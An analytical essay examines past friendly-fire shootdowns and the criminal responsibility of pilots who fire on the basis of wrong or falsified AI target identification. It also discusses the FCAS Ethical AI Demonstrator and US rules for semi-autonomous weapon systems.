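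Only Captain Jim Wang, who supervised the controllers, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him in June 1995. Another controller received a reprimand as nonjudicial punishment, which a commander can impose without a trial. The remaining three received administrative reprimands. The Air Force had also charged two senior officers of the operation with dereliction but dismissed the charges before any hearing.

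Victims' families complained that the military was holding nobody seriously accountable. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing on the case, the Air Force's chief of staff disqualified both pilots from aviation service for three years. He also disqualified three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long. GAO found no evidence that superiors had improperly influenced the legal decisions, but it couldn't rule out such influence because the Pentagon refused to let it interview the officers who made the decisions.

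### The bomb at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Canadian soldiers were practising with machine guns and anti-tank weapons at Tarnak Farm, a former Taliban firing range near Kandahar, Afghanistan. Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard, each flying an F-16, saw the firing from 23,000 feet on their way home from a ten-hour patrol. Schmidt interpreted the flashes in the dark partly from what he had been told; no identification system had mislabelled the soldiers.

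He said he had been told that the Taliban might ambush aircraft around Kandahar, and that nobody had mentioned a live-fire exercise. He asked permission to fire his cannon, and the controller told him to stand by. Umbach, the flight leader, said they should make sure the people below weren't friendly. The AWACS controller then told the pilots to "hold fire" and asked for more information.

About a minute later, Schmidt reported men on a road and what looked like artillery firing at the aircraft, and said he was attacking in self-defence. According to the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, the Canadian investigation, his 500-pound laser-guided bomb killed four soldiers and injured eight. Thirty-two seconds after Schmidt said he had released the bomb, the controller told the pilots that the troops were friendly.

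Just before the release, Umbach reminded Schmidt to check his weapon switches. Schmidt later said he took this as agreement that they had to defend themselves. As with "Tally two", a pilot heard a colleague's ambiguous words as support for what he already believed.

It is fairer to judge Schmidt by whether he could have safely waited another half a minute if he had been right about the ambush than by the fact, clear afterwards, that the soldiers weren't shooting at him. Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, who eventually decided the case, thought Schmidt could have waited safely by marking the position with his targeting equipment, taking evasive action and staying at a safe distance until the controller came back to him. Instead, Schmidt descended towards the firing.

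Stephen Sargeant, the US general who led the American inquiry, gave evidence at the pretrial hearing that helped both sides. He said no reasonable pilot would have seen the firing as a threat, and that even a pilot who did would have been unreasonable to turn, descend and slow down. But he also said that a pilot who suddenly found himself where Schmidt ended up, at 14,000 feet and four nautical miles from the firing, could reasonably have dropped the bomb. Schmidt therefore looks much less culpable if we consider only his decision to drop the bomb than if we also consider how he came to be in danger. It seems right to consider both, since he had chosen to fly into that position against his controller's instructions.

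The defence also pointed to the amphetamines the Air Force gave pilots to keep them awake on long missions, and to the confusion of war. The Canadian board considered the pilots ultimately responsible, but it also found faults in air coordination and mission planning, and thought correcting them might have prevented the bombing. No controller or planner appears to have faced charges.

### From manslaughter to dereliction

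In September 2002 the Air Force charged both pilots with four counts of manslaughter, eight of aggravated assault and one of dereliction of duty. It later dismissed the charges against Umbach, reprimanded him for failures of leadership and let him retire. In June 2003 it reduced the charges against Schmidt to dereliction alone.

Schmidt accepted a hearing before a general in place of a court-martial, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty of dereliction, fined him nearly $5,700 and reprimanded him. This was nonjudicial punishment, not a criminal conviction. The Air Force had used the same procedure for one of the controllers in 1994.

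In his letter of reprimand, Carlson accused Schmidt of more than carelessness. He wrote that Schmidt had "blatantly disobeyed" the instruction to hold fire and had used self-defence as a pretext to attack a target he had run out of patience with. The missing information about the exercise helps to explain the bombing if Schmidt believed that his flight leader was under attack, but explains much less if self-defence was only a pretext.

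Because there was no court-martial, no jury heard the evidence on that point. In April 2006 Schmidt sued the Air Force for publishing the reprimand, which he claimed broke the settlement that had led him to give up a court-martial, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Tarnak Farms Pilot Sues Air Force*. A federal judge, Jeanne Scott, ruled against him in *Schmidt v. United States Air Force* (2007), holding that the public's interest in seeing how the government had dealt with its pilot outweighed his privacy. Her ruling did not settle whether Carlson was right about the bombing.

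### Orange panels in southern Iraq

On 28 March 2003, two Idaho Air National Guard pilots flying A-10 ground-attack aircraft fired on a British patrol of four armoured vehicles north of Basra. They killed Lance-Corporal of Horse Matty Hull and wounded five other soldiers. The pilots could see the vehicles from 12,000 feet. Each vehicle carried the coalition's agreed markings, including orange panels on top.

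The pilots asked a ground controller whether there were friendly forces in the area, and he told them there were none. But according to British press analyses of the cockpit recording, they had asked about the area around some Iraqi vehicles, and the British patrol was to the west of it. Neither pilot gave the controller the patrol's exact position to check. He may have answered correctly about an area that did not include the vehicles they attacked. Fusion software makes the same kind of mistake when it attaches a correct measurement to the wrong track during the association step.

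The pilots noticed the orange panels but convinced themselves that the panels were orange rocket launchers. This can happen when someone treats a report as certain, because they then have to find another explanation for any evidence against it. Suppose the pilots had thought there was a 1 percent chance that the controller's answer didn't apply to these vehicles and that the vehicles were friendly. Suppose also that such panels were 1,000 times as common on coalition vehicles as on Iraqi ones. On seeing the panels, the pilots should have concluded that the vehicles were about ten times as likely to be friendly as Iraqi. If they had put the chance at zero, no number of panels would have changed their minds.

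They could also have waited. One pilot, a major, asked for an artillery round to mark the target area and clear up the confusion, but the other, a lieutenant colonel, attacked before it came. A British Army board of inquiry found in 2004 that the major, not a controller on the ground, had authorised the attack. The lieutenant colonel then attacked again while still unsure what the vehicles were, and Hull died in that second attack. Soon afterwards, a controller told them to stop because they had probably hit their own side.

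### The American inquiry and the British inquest

The US Air Force investigated the attack in 2003 but did not publish the results at the time, and neither pilot faced a court-martial. According to British press reports in 2007, an inquiry had cleared the pilots. According to other accounts, the investigators found that both pilots were overloaded, communicated badly and failed to recognise the panels. In these accounts, the investigators recommended administrative or disciplinary action, but senior Pentagon officials then cleared the pilots. The evidence that those officials cleared them is weak, but no punishment of either pilot is publicly known.

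Andrew Walker, a coroner in Oxfordshire, held the inquest into Hull's death because the bodies of British service personnel killed abroad came home through an airbase there. The US government did not send the pilots to give evidence, and parts of the US report the inquest received were blacked out. Walker saw the cockpit video in private but could not show it in court until *The Sun* published a leaked copy in February 2007. A British controller involved in the incident testified that it would not have happened if the pilots had followed British procedures.

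On 16 March 2007, Walker ruled that Hull had been unlawfully killed. He said the attack had "no lawful reason" and was criminal in that respect. But a coroner establishes who died and how, and cannot convict anyone, so the verdict did not make either pilot guilty of a crime.

The American investigation and the inquest broadly agreed on what went wrong, if the less favourable accounts of the investigation are accurate. But the Air Force had to decide whether to discipline its own officers, while Walker had to decide whether the killing was lawful. The inquest's obvious weakness was that Walker never heard the pilots explain in person what they had believed, which would have been central to any criminal trial. The Americans could question the pilots, but published too little for Hull's family to judge whether the decision to take no action was justified.

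### Why the outcomes differed

| | Iraq, 1994 | Afghanistan, 2002 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| Told to hold fire beforehand | No | Yes | Not as far as is known |
| Pilots charged | One of two | Both | Neither |
| Other officers charged | Seven | None known | None known |
| Heaviest penalty for a pilot | Reprimand, three years' disqualification from aviation service | Dereliction finding, reprimand, fine | None known |

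The penalties did not depend only on how many people died. Schmidt, who attacked after being told to hold fire, was the only pilot a commander found guilty of an offence. Disobedience is fairly easy to prove when the instruction is on the radio recording. Proving that a three-second look at a helicopter was criminally careless is much harder, especially when controllers, planners and equipment had also failed. Three cases under different commanders can't establish a rule, and the Air Force may have been under more pressure when the dead were an ally's soldiers and that ally had published its own inquiry.

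Schmidt also received better guidance over the radio than the other pilots did. In 1994 the pilots reported their contact twice to an AWACS crew that was receiving the helicopters' IFF replies, but the crew didn't tell them about any friendly aircraft. In 2003 the pilots asked about friendly forces and got a reassuring answer about the wrong place. The pilots in both cases could say that they had consulted someone and been misled. Schmidt's controller didn't yet know who was on the ground but had told him to hold fire, which would have saved the Canadians if he had complied.

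## How wrong or falsified AI information changes a pilot's culpability

The pilots in those cases relied on their own eyes and what colleagues told them over the radio. No court is known to have judged a pilot who fired because an AI model misidentified the target. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) found that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system. Existing law still gives a fair idea of how a court would judge such a pilot, and much depends on who was in the other aircraft.

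### Allies and airliners

A pilot who shoots down an ally answers mainly to their own country's military law. The law of war has little bearing because its rules on targets protect civilians and others outside the fighting, not a force's own combatants. Friendly fire differs from most accidental killings because the pilot meant to kill someone. The US Army definition quoted in Hart (2004) covers weapons used "with the intent to kill the enemy" that cause unintended deaths or injuries. A prosecutor therefore has to show that the pilot was careless in identifying the target.

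The charges after the 1994 and 2002 attacks correspond to different degrees of carelessness. In American military law, involuntary manslaughter can be based on "culpable negligence", a gross disregard for the danger to others. Negligent homicide requires only ordinary carelessness that kills someone, and an officer can be guilty of dereliction of duty even if nobody is hurt.

If the other aircraft is an airliner, the pilot's country can bring the same charges, but the law of war also applies. A national court or, in some cases, the International Criminal Court (ICC) could try the pilot for a war crime. The ICC's members include Britain and Norway, which fly the F-35, and Sweden, which makes the Gripen. The United States and Israel have not joined.

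### What the pilot has to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States accepts a similar duty as customary law. The Lieber Institute article on uncrewed aircraft stresses that the duty requires diligence, not success. Whether a pilot has met it therefore depends on whether they did everything practicable to verify the target, not on whether the aircraft they hit was an airliner or an enemy fighter.

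The Harvard manual gives more detailed guidance for air combat. According to ISMLLW's *Harvard Manual presentation* (2025), experts adopted it in Bern in 2009 as a restatement of existing law, so it doesn't bind anyone by itself. The text from HPCR (2014), the Harvard programme behind the manual, lists nine kinds of evidence that may help verify an aircraft before an attack. The table groups them and applies them to the contact at 20 miles in the invented encounter.

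| Evidence in the Harvard manual | Could the pilot use it at 20 miles? |
|---|---|
| Visual identification | No |
| Replies to radio warnings | Only with enough time to call and wait |
| Infrared, radar and electronic signatures | Yes, but the AI label may already include them |
| Identification modes and codes | Yes, but the AI label may already include them |
| Number and formation of aircraft | Usually |
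| Altitude, speed, track and flight profile | Yes |
| Air traffic control information | If a controller has it |

An AI label isn't on the list, and adding it as a tenth item would be a mistake because software computes the label from some of the other nine. Lockheed's model at Nellis, for example, used radio emissions, which are electronic signatures. A pilot who sees the label and then asks a controller about airline flights is using evidence separate from the label.

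How much a pilot can feasibly check depends on the danger. The manual tells pilots to use the best means available, "having regard to the immediacy of any potential threat". Thirty-five seconds is enough time to ask the controller a question, but probably not to call an airliner on an emergency frequency and get an answer. But if the contact threatened nobody, the pilot could also have turned away and gained more time.

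Much of the checking has to happen before take-off, because a pilot can compare a contact with a flight plan only if someone has passed the plan on. The manual extends the duty of care to everyone who plans, orders or carries out an air attack. It also recommends procedures that keep commanders continuously informed of airline routes and flight plans.

Under the Harvard manual, an attacker in doubt must presume that an airliner is not contributing to military action. The *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) has a similar rule and lets the attacker rebut the presumption "on a balance of probabilities", which means showing that military use is more likely than not.

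That would be a very weak general test for firing. In the earlier example, a contact with one hostile label had a 62.5 percent chance of being hostile, so it would pass. But these presumptions concern whether someone is using a normally exempt aircraft for military purposes. They don't set a percentage for deciding whether an unseen contact is an airliner. The duty to verify is more useful for that decision, because it depends on what else the pilot could find out. A pilot who fires at 62.5 percent without using the 35 seconds to ask the controller has probably breached that duty.

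### What the pilot knew

Breaching the duty to verify isn't a war crime by itself. Neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, makes a failure to take precautions a crime (Bo, 2022, *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A prosecutor has to prove an unlawful attack and a guilty state of mind.

A pilot has intent if they mean to hit an airliner, or know that the target is one and fire anyway. A reckless pilot sees a serious risk that the contact is an airliner and takes that risk without good reason. A negligent pilot doesn't notice the risk, but a reasonably careful pilot in the same cockpit would. A pilot can also be wrong about a contact without intent, recklessness or negligence.

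Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge includes being aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is a much stricter standard than knowing that it might. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the mental element the crime requires.

The same mistake can lead to different verdicts in different courts, depending on the mental state the crime requires. If the crime requires intent, an honest mistake is a defence even if it was unreasonable, but if the crime requires only negligence, the mistake must also be reasonable. A pilot who carelessly trusted a wrong label and shot down an airliner might therefore be acquitted in The Hague and convicted of negligent homicide at home. Judges in The Hague can still treat the unreasonableness of a mistake as evidence, because they are less likely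 to believe that a pilot sincerely held an absurd belief.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether a reckless attack on civilians is a war crime. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks, and Bo reports that lawyers have interpreted the word to include recklessness. The Rome Statute excludes recklessness, but it is less clear whether the Statute also excludes *dolus eventualis*, a similar concept from continental law in which a person foresees a possible result and accepts it.

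The argument for including recklessness is that some people who take risks are much worse than people who make honest mistakes. A pilot who knows that three in eight hostile labels are wrong, and fires on one without checking, has knowingly risked other people's lives. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that accepting lower standards such as recklessness would better reflect the wrong done by someone who knowingly accepts the risk of killing civilians in an AI-assisted attack.

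Cox (2021), in *Recklessness, Intent and War Crimes*, challenges the claim that customary law already covers recklessness. That claim relies on the rulings of international tribunals, which he considers only a secondary source of custom. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. The International Criminal Court is therefore more likely to adopt the narrow interpretation. A country that has joined Additional Protocol I has a stronger basis for prosecuting reckless attacks in its own courts.

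The dispute may affect fewer pilots than it seems to. Bo's 2021 article concludes that most cases where people and machines work together would not meet even the lower standards, because the machine changes what the person perceives. A pilot who sees only the word "hostile" is not aware of any particular risk to disregard.

### Six versions of one encounter

Suppose the contact at 20 miles is an airliner, or an allied fighter with a failed transponder. Commanders have authorised pilots to fire on contacts that the aircraft's AI labels hostile, and the pilot fires when this one is 10 miles away. How much the pilot is to blame depends greatly on what the pilot knew.

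| What happened | Pilot's blame | Whose blame rises |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing contradicted the wrong label | Little or none | Testers or commanders who could have prevented the error; possibly nobody |
| The pilot ignored a contrary sign | Substantial | Designers and trainers, if most pilots would have missed it |
| The pilot knew such labels were often wrong | High | The commander who authorised firing on them |
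| The enemy falsified the label | Little or none, unless the pilot could have detected it | The enemy, and commanders who ignored warnings |
| Someone on the pilot's own side falsified the label or hid a known fault | Little or none | Whoever did so |
| The pilot overrode a correct warning | Usually the highest | Those who fielded the system, if its warnings were often false |

A pilot has a good defence to every charge discussed so far if nothing contradicted the AI's label, because the mistake was then honest and reasonable. This would be the case if, for example, the contact flew like a fighter and gave no reply, and the controller knew of no friendly or civilian flight there.

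Other people may still be at fault. The Swiss Armed Forces' *Manual Law of Air and Missile Warfare* warns that precise weapons can go "precisely wrong", for example because of faulty intelligence or data. It adds that accurate attacks depend on trained users, correctly loaded data and well-maintained equipment. Investigators would ask whether testers had tried the model on the ally's radar and whether commanders had obtained the airline routes. If everyone did this work well and the model made one of its expected rare errors, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

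In another version, the contact is climbing slowly along an airline route and responding to civilian radar. A pilot who noticed this and fired anyway was probably reckless, while one who missed it was negligent if a careful pilot would have noticed it. Negligence is harder to judge here because automation bias affects careful people too. Investigators could put other trained pilots through the same encounter in a simulator. If nine in ten hold fire, the pilot who fired fell below a standard that colleagues could meet, but if most fire, the display or the training is more likely to be at fault.

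Suppose instead that the squadron's briefing had warned that three in eight hostile labels in this area were wrong. A pilot who fires on such a label alone knows the risk, so a defence of mistake is weak. This is the clearest case of recklessness among the six. The pilot still lacks the knowledge the Rome Statute normally requires, because he or she thinks this contact is more likely hostile than not.

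If the errors are independent, the chance that eight contacts with this label are all hostile is 2.3 percent (0.625⁸). The commander who authorised such shots therefore knows that after eight of them, someone will almost certainly have fired on the wrong aircraft, even though no single pilot was certain of doing so.

This doesn't show that the commander intended that death. Any weapon used often enough will eventually kill someone by mistake, even a missile that fails once in 10,000 launches. This case differs in how large the risk was and how easily the commander could have reduced it. A second independent source would have raised the probability that a contact was hostile to 98.1 percent. Bo notes that states haven't agreed on how much error is too much, or on what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful in itself.

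A pilot who fires because of a label the enemy falsified is about as culpable as one misled by an accidental error. If the display, the controller's answer and the time available were the same in both cases, the pilot had the same reasons to fire and deserves the same judgement. The enemy bears more blame for falsifying the label, but this does not excuse any carelessness by the pilot. But a pilot who had heard that morning that the enemy was imitating this signal should have looked for other evidence. If the pilot's commander knew of the trick and told nobody, the commander bears more of the blame.

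Deliberate falsification on the pilot's own side is rarer but legally simpler. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. An officer on the data link who relabeled an airliner "hostile" to get it shot down would be guilty of committing the crime through the pilot.

Concealing a fault is harder to prosecute. Suppose an engineer discovers that the model mistakes an ally's upgraded radar for an enemy's, and a manager hides this from the squadrons to protect a delivery date. The pilots then can't allow for the fault. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) treats designers as accountable for how well a system performs and operators as accountable for using it as intended. It gives the Boeing 737 Max crashes as an example of what can happen when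 flight crews don't receive information about a system.

The manager deserves much more blame than the pilot, but would probably not be liable under the Rome Statute even if the victims were civilians. The Statute makes someone liable for helping with a crime only if their purpose was to make the crime easier, and the manager's purpose was to deliver on time. A commander who joined in the concealment might also avoid liability, because Article 28 holds commanders responsible for crimes that their forces commit, and the deceived pilot committed none. Prosecution under national law is more promising, with charges such as manslaughter or, for officers, dereliction.

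Finally, the pilot may wrongly override a system that is right, which would take very strong evidence to justify. In the earlier example with 5 hostile contacts in 100, only about 1 in 370 of the contacts that the classifier does not label hostile is an enemy. To raise that probability to the 98 percent threshold for firing, the pilot would need evidence about 18,000 times as common among enemies as among other aircraft, and few things a pilot can observe at 20 miles are that conclusive.

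Overriding the system can still be understandable if it has often mislabelled enemies as friendly. In that case, whoever kept it in service shares the blame. An override also does not prove intent, since the pilot may have sincerely believed the warning was false. But a pilot who received a warning can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

A correct warning may also arrive after launch. At the speeds in the earlier example, the missile would take about 17 seconds to reach a target approaching from 10 miles away. Under the Harvard manual, an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Some missiles depend on guidance from the launching aircraft, so the pilot might be able to make them miss by stopping that guidance.

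Whether doing nothing in those 17 seconds could be a war crime is also an open question. Bo explains that most national systems treat a failure to act like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and that Additional Protocol I supports this for its gravest violations. The Rome Statute has no such general clause because its drafters removed one. In any system, the pilot must also have been able to stop the attack. If the missile guides itself after launch and can't be recalled, any culpability must rest on the decision to fire.

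### Why the pilot stays responsible

One view is that the pilot remains responsible whatever the display showed. Delegates to UN talks on autonomous weapons seem to agree that legal responsibility lies with humans, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. In a crewed fighter, the pilot is the last human who can stop the attack. Pilots already weigh evidence from fallible radars and controllers, and an AI label is one more piece of evidence. If the label automatically excused them, they would have a reason to avoid looking at other evidence, since anything they noticed could be used against them.

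This is convincing for the pilots who ignored the airline route, gambled on a label they knew to be unreliable, or overrode a warning. For the deceived pilots, it depends on what "responsible" means. They should have to explain why they fired, as should any pilot who has killed the wrong people. But punishing them wouldn't make other pilots check more carefully, because there was nothing more to check, and it might make other pilots hesitate against real enemies.

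The agreement at the UN talks requires a human to be responsible, but it doesn't specify which human. It could be the commander who authorised the shot or the manager who hid the fault.

### A gap in responsibility

Others fear that with AI there will sometimes be nobody to hold responsible, because a learning machine may do harm that its makers didn't intend and its users couldn't foresee, and the machine itself can't be guilty. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for autonomous machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow later applied it to weapons, according to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*.

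Most of this literature concerns weapons that choose their own targets. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) mentions that such a weapon might shoot down a passenger jet without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes a wider gap in responsibility that includes attacks by "a human relying on an algorithm", which would cover a fighter pilot.

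The argument applies when the AI's label is wrong and nothing contradicts it. It also applies to a variation on the hidden-fault case in which nobody hid the fault. An engineer knows that the model misreads a certain radar, a planner knows that an ally has just installed that radar, and the pilot knows neither fact. Together they have enough information to prevent the shootdown, but none of them knows enough to be reckless. Someone may still be negligent for not putting the engineer and the planner in contact.

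Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, replies that war already has this gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the sincere belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be civilian. Heller thinks a gap that AI creates is a concern only if it is larger than the present one, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do. Bo answers that the present gap is itself a failure that nobody should accept as inevitable, and that human and machine errors are too entangled to compare this way.

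Part of their disagreement is about whether to count the number of mistaken shootdowns for which nobody is culpable or their share of the total. Suppose that without AI, pilots would mistakenly shoot down 20 aircraft in a war, and somebody would be culpable in 10 of those cases. With AI they mistakenly shoot down 8, and somebody is culpable in only 1. The number for which nobody is culpable falls from 10 to 7, so Heller's gap shrinks. But the share rises from half to seven-eighths, so any one victim's family is much less likely to see somebody held to account.

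Avoiding 12 shootdowns surely matters more than the change in proportion. But the figures are invented, and little public evidence shows that AI identification reduces errors in fighters. A force that rarely has to blame anyone may also be less motivated to find out what went wrong.

Past attacks on the wrong target support Bo's point that the gap isn't all due to blameless accidents. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, argue that some attacks described as mistakes are criminal, though those responsible often escape liability. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 staff and patients. No AI is known to have been involved. *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2016) reports that the military disciplined 16 people administratively, and describes the killings as reckless or negligent, not intentional. No one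 was criminally charged, which left open how many of the errors were innocent.

Even if no individual is guilty, the state may still owe the victims something. The Rome Statute does not affect the responsibility of states, and Hathaway and Khan argue that the law requires states to prevent some mistakes. Crootof proposes making states liable for serious harm caused by autonomous weapons, much as a company may have to compensate people it has injured even if it committed no crime. Extending this liability to AI identification would help the victims' families in the version where nothing contradicted the label, even though nobody would go to prison.

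### Blame without control

A different worry is that the pilot will always be blamed. Bo cites research on aviation accidents showing that as automated systems took over more control of flights, responsibility remained focused on the pilot. She also uses Jonathan Kwik's idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

*Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* (Couch and Miller, 2025), a presentation from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, lists conditions that can deprive a person of a real choice, including too little time, too little awareness of the situation, badly calibrated trust and missing controls. A pilot with 35 seconds and an unexplained label may face several of these at once. Couch and Miller add that a human can't be in the loop for a single decision while AI speeds that decision up. If they are right, an air force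 that buys AI to make pilots decide faster can't also rely on their careful judgement as its main safeguard.

This argument is strong for a pilot whom the enemy deceived, and stronger for one whose own side hid a fault. It applies partly to a pilot who missed a contrary sign, if the sign was hard to find among the other symbols on the display. It doesn't apply to a pilot who knew the error rate and fired on the basis of a single label, because that pilot could have asked for a second source. It also doesn't apply to a pilot who overrode a correct warning with time to spare.

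The three earlier cases give only limited support to the idea that pilots take the blame. After the 1994 shootdown, the Air Force charged five officers aboard the AWACS, and one of them was the only person to stand trial. The lead pilot wasn't charged. Investigators can evidently consider the responsibility of people other than the person who fired. But every officer charged was part of the military operation, and an engineer at a manufacturer would be much further removed from the event.

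Such an engineer could argue in defence that the pilot's decision to fire broke the causal connection between a faulty model and the deaths. The officer who investigated the AWACS crew in 1994 reasoned similarly when he rejected negligent homicide because he considered the pilots' misidentification an unforeseeable intervening act. The engineer's argument would be unconvincing, because a "hostile" label exists to influence the decision to fire, and the engineer should expect pilots to follow it. Bo thinks such cases will depend largely on what the developer and the user could foresee, which may be difficult to establish if nobody can explain how the model reached its output.

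### Better information and higher standards

The last view is that AI should make us less forgiving of pilots. The Lieber Institute article makes the best case for it. Which precautions are feasible depends on the information reasonably available, so a pilot with a clearer picture and more time has to take more precautions. Uncrewed aircraft that fly ahead and draw enemy fire may give pilots both. A misjudgement that was once excusable in the confusion of combat could then count as a failure of diligence.

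On this view, the pilot who ignored the airline route is more blameworthy in a modern fighter than in one from 1991, because the modern display makes the route easier to see. So is the pilot who overrode a correct warning. A pilot who knows a label's error rate is also held to a higher standard, because they know when to ask for more evidence.

The deceived pilots are a problem for this view. A fused display may look clearer without being more accurate, for example if the enemy has falsified the signal behind it or an engineer has hidden a fault. The pilot would then have less reason for doubt than in an older aircraft, and it would be perverse to demand more doubt because the display looked clear. The article warns that the law may judge pilots who fail to notice a degraded system because that system was supposed to reduce confusion. Judging them on that basis seems fair only if they had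 some way to notice the problem.

An aircraft can also receive information that never reaches the pilot. Suppose the fighter's receivers pick up the airliner's civilian transponder, but the software gives the signal little weight and displays only "hostile". The pilot has no feasible way to use the signal. The designers could have made use of it, so the higher standard should apply to them and to the commanders who accepted the display.

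If the duty of care applied only to pilots, an air force would have an incentive to hide error rates and contrary evidence from them. This would protect the pilots from blame but make them more likely to kill the wrong people. The Harvard manual's duty of care works against this incentive because it covers those who plan and order attacks as well as those who carry them out.

Any of these standards requires proof of what the pilot could see. The Lieber Institute article recommends a tamper-evident record of the software version, the sensor inputs relayed to the pilot, the times of any warnings, and the pilot's overrides. Without one, investigators might not be able to tell whether the pilot ignored an airline route or the display never showed it.

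## How identification displays are designed and tested

A record of what the display showed helps investigators only after a shootdown. To prevent one, designers have to decide what the pilot should see. Engineers built a simulator, the Ethical AI Demonstrator, to explore that question for Europe's Future Combat Air System (FCAS).

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

France, Germany and Spain planned FCAS as a new fighter, drones to fly with it, and a secure network called the combat cloud to connect them. Airbus, which led the German part, hired the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and the Munich company DMI to develop the demonstrator with former fighter pilots. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the aim was to lay the foundations for certifying FCAS.

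*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a working version. The user plays the operator of a drone flying ahead of the main force. A video shows military vehicles among civilian infrastructure, and an AI model marks the ones it identifies as enemy air-defence systems. The operator can confirm or reject each identification, or mark the object for further investigation. The video comes from Airbus's pilot-training simulator, but the model is one of Airbus's target-recognition programs. The targets are on the ground, so the task is quite different from identifying an aircraft beyond visual range.

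The vehicle in the scenario is the SA-22, a Russian air-defence system mounted on a truck. It suits the scenario because it is easy to mistake for a harmless vehicle. Koch and Grohs (2023) point out in *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* that a tarpaulin may cover its weapons and that many civilian and friendly military trucks look similar. The United Arab Emirates mounts the system on German trucks.

The demonstrator also shows a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected the model's identification. A method called LIME produces it by hiding different parts of the picture, running the model again each time and estimating how much each part contributed to the result. Suppose the model's score for "air-defence system" drops from 0.9 to 0.4 when LIME hides the missile tubes, but hardly changes when it hides the cab. The heatmap will highlight the tubes. If it highlights the cab instead,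 the operator has good reason to reject the identification, since a civilian truck can have the same cab. But the heatmap can't show whether the tubes are real, so a decoy with dummy tubes would look convincing.

A fighter pilot usually has no such picture. *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022) proposed some features that would be more useful in a cockpit. Users would do the same task with and without AI, for comparison. They could ask how confident the system was in each type of sensor, and which sensor had "tipped the scales" towards a hostile identification.

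Software could answer that last question by leaving out one source at a time and recalculating the probability. In the earlier example with two independent hostile labels, the contact is 98.1 percent likely to be hostile with both labels and 62.5 percent likely with either one alone. The decision to fire therefore depends on both labels, and the pilot has a reason to ask where each came from.

Koch also wanted the system to check targets against the rules of engagement, as far as fixed rules allow, but he recognises that setting a probability threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. That is the error rate for contacts that only just reach a 98 percent threshold. Osswald and colleagues do not describe the sensor comparison or the rules check in the 2023 version, so both may have remained plans.

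### From discussions to requirements

The engineers hoped that using the demonstrator would help them discover what FCAS needed. They started from an Airbus white paper, which FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) summarises. The white paper assessed eight possible uses of AI with an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Koch then discussed the scenarios with German Air Force officers. The software collects users' reactions, which could show engineers where people were confused or uneasy, but neither user results nor a list of requirements drawn from them seems to have been published.

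The FCAS Forum, the expert group that accompanied this work, also considered IEEE 7000, a standard process for dealing with ethical concerns during design. The standard was written with non-military systems in mind, and the group heard reasons why it might not fully fit FCAS. Such a group should study accidents as well as principles. Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one in 2003, yet according to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), someone at the same meeting cited the Patriot as having worked with highly automated functions for 30 years "without raising any significant questions".

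Koch and Grohs date the demonstrator's first version to October 2022 and its second to March 2023. They proposed an extension that would gather feedback from the German Air Force, but there seems to be no public news of a later version.

In June 2026 France and Germany agreed to scrap the fighter itself (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). Existing contracts were due to end that year, and German and Spanish companies wanted public money for the technology to continue (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*). Work on the combat cloud is to continue, and Germany plans to decide on its next steps in the first quarter of 2027, according to UA.News (*Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*). The demonstrator's ideas could still be useful for the cloud, which would carry identity labels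 between aircraft whichever fighter Germany chooses.

### Rules for systems that only advise

American rules on autonomous weapons probably cover a system that only advises a pilot, if it is part of an armed aircraft. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous functions, including those on armed platforms with a crew aboard. Under its definitions, a weapon system can be semi-autonomous if software identifies possible targets and cues an operator, who then chooses which to engage.

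The directive requires realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and regression tests after software changes to check that old functions still work. Commanders and operators must use such systems with appropriate care (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). But the directive sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify what evidence a display must show. A display that showed only the word "hostile" might comply if testers were satisfied that pilots understood it.

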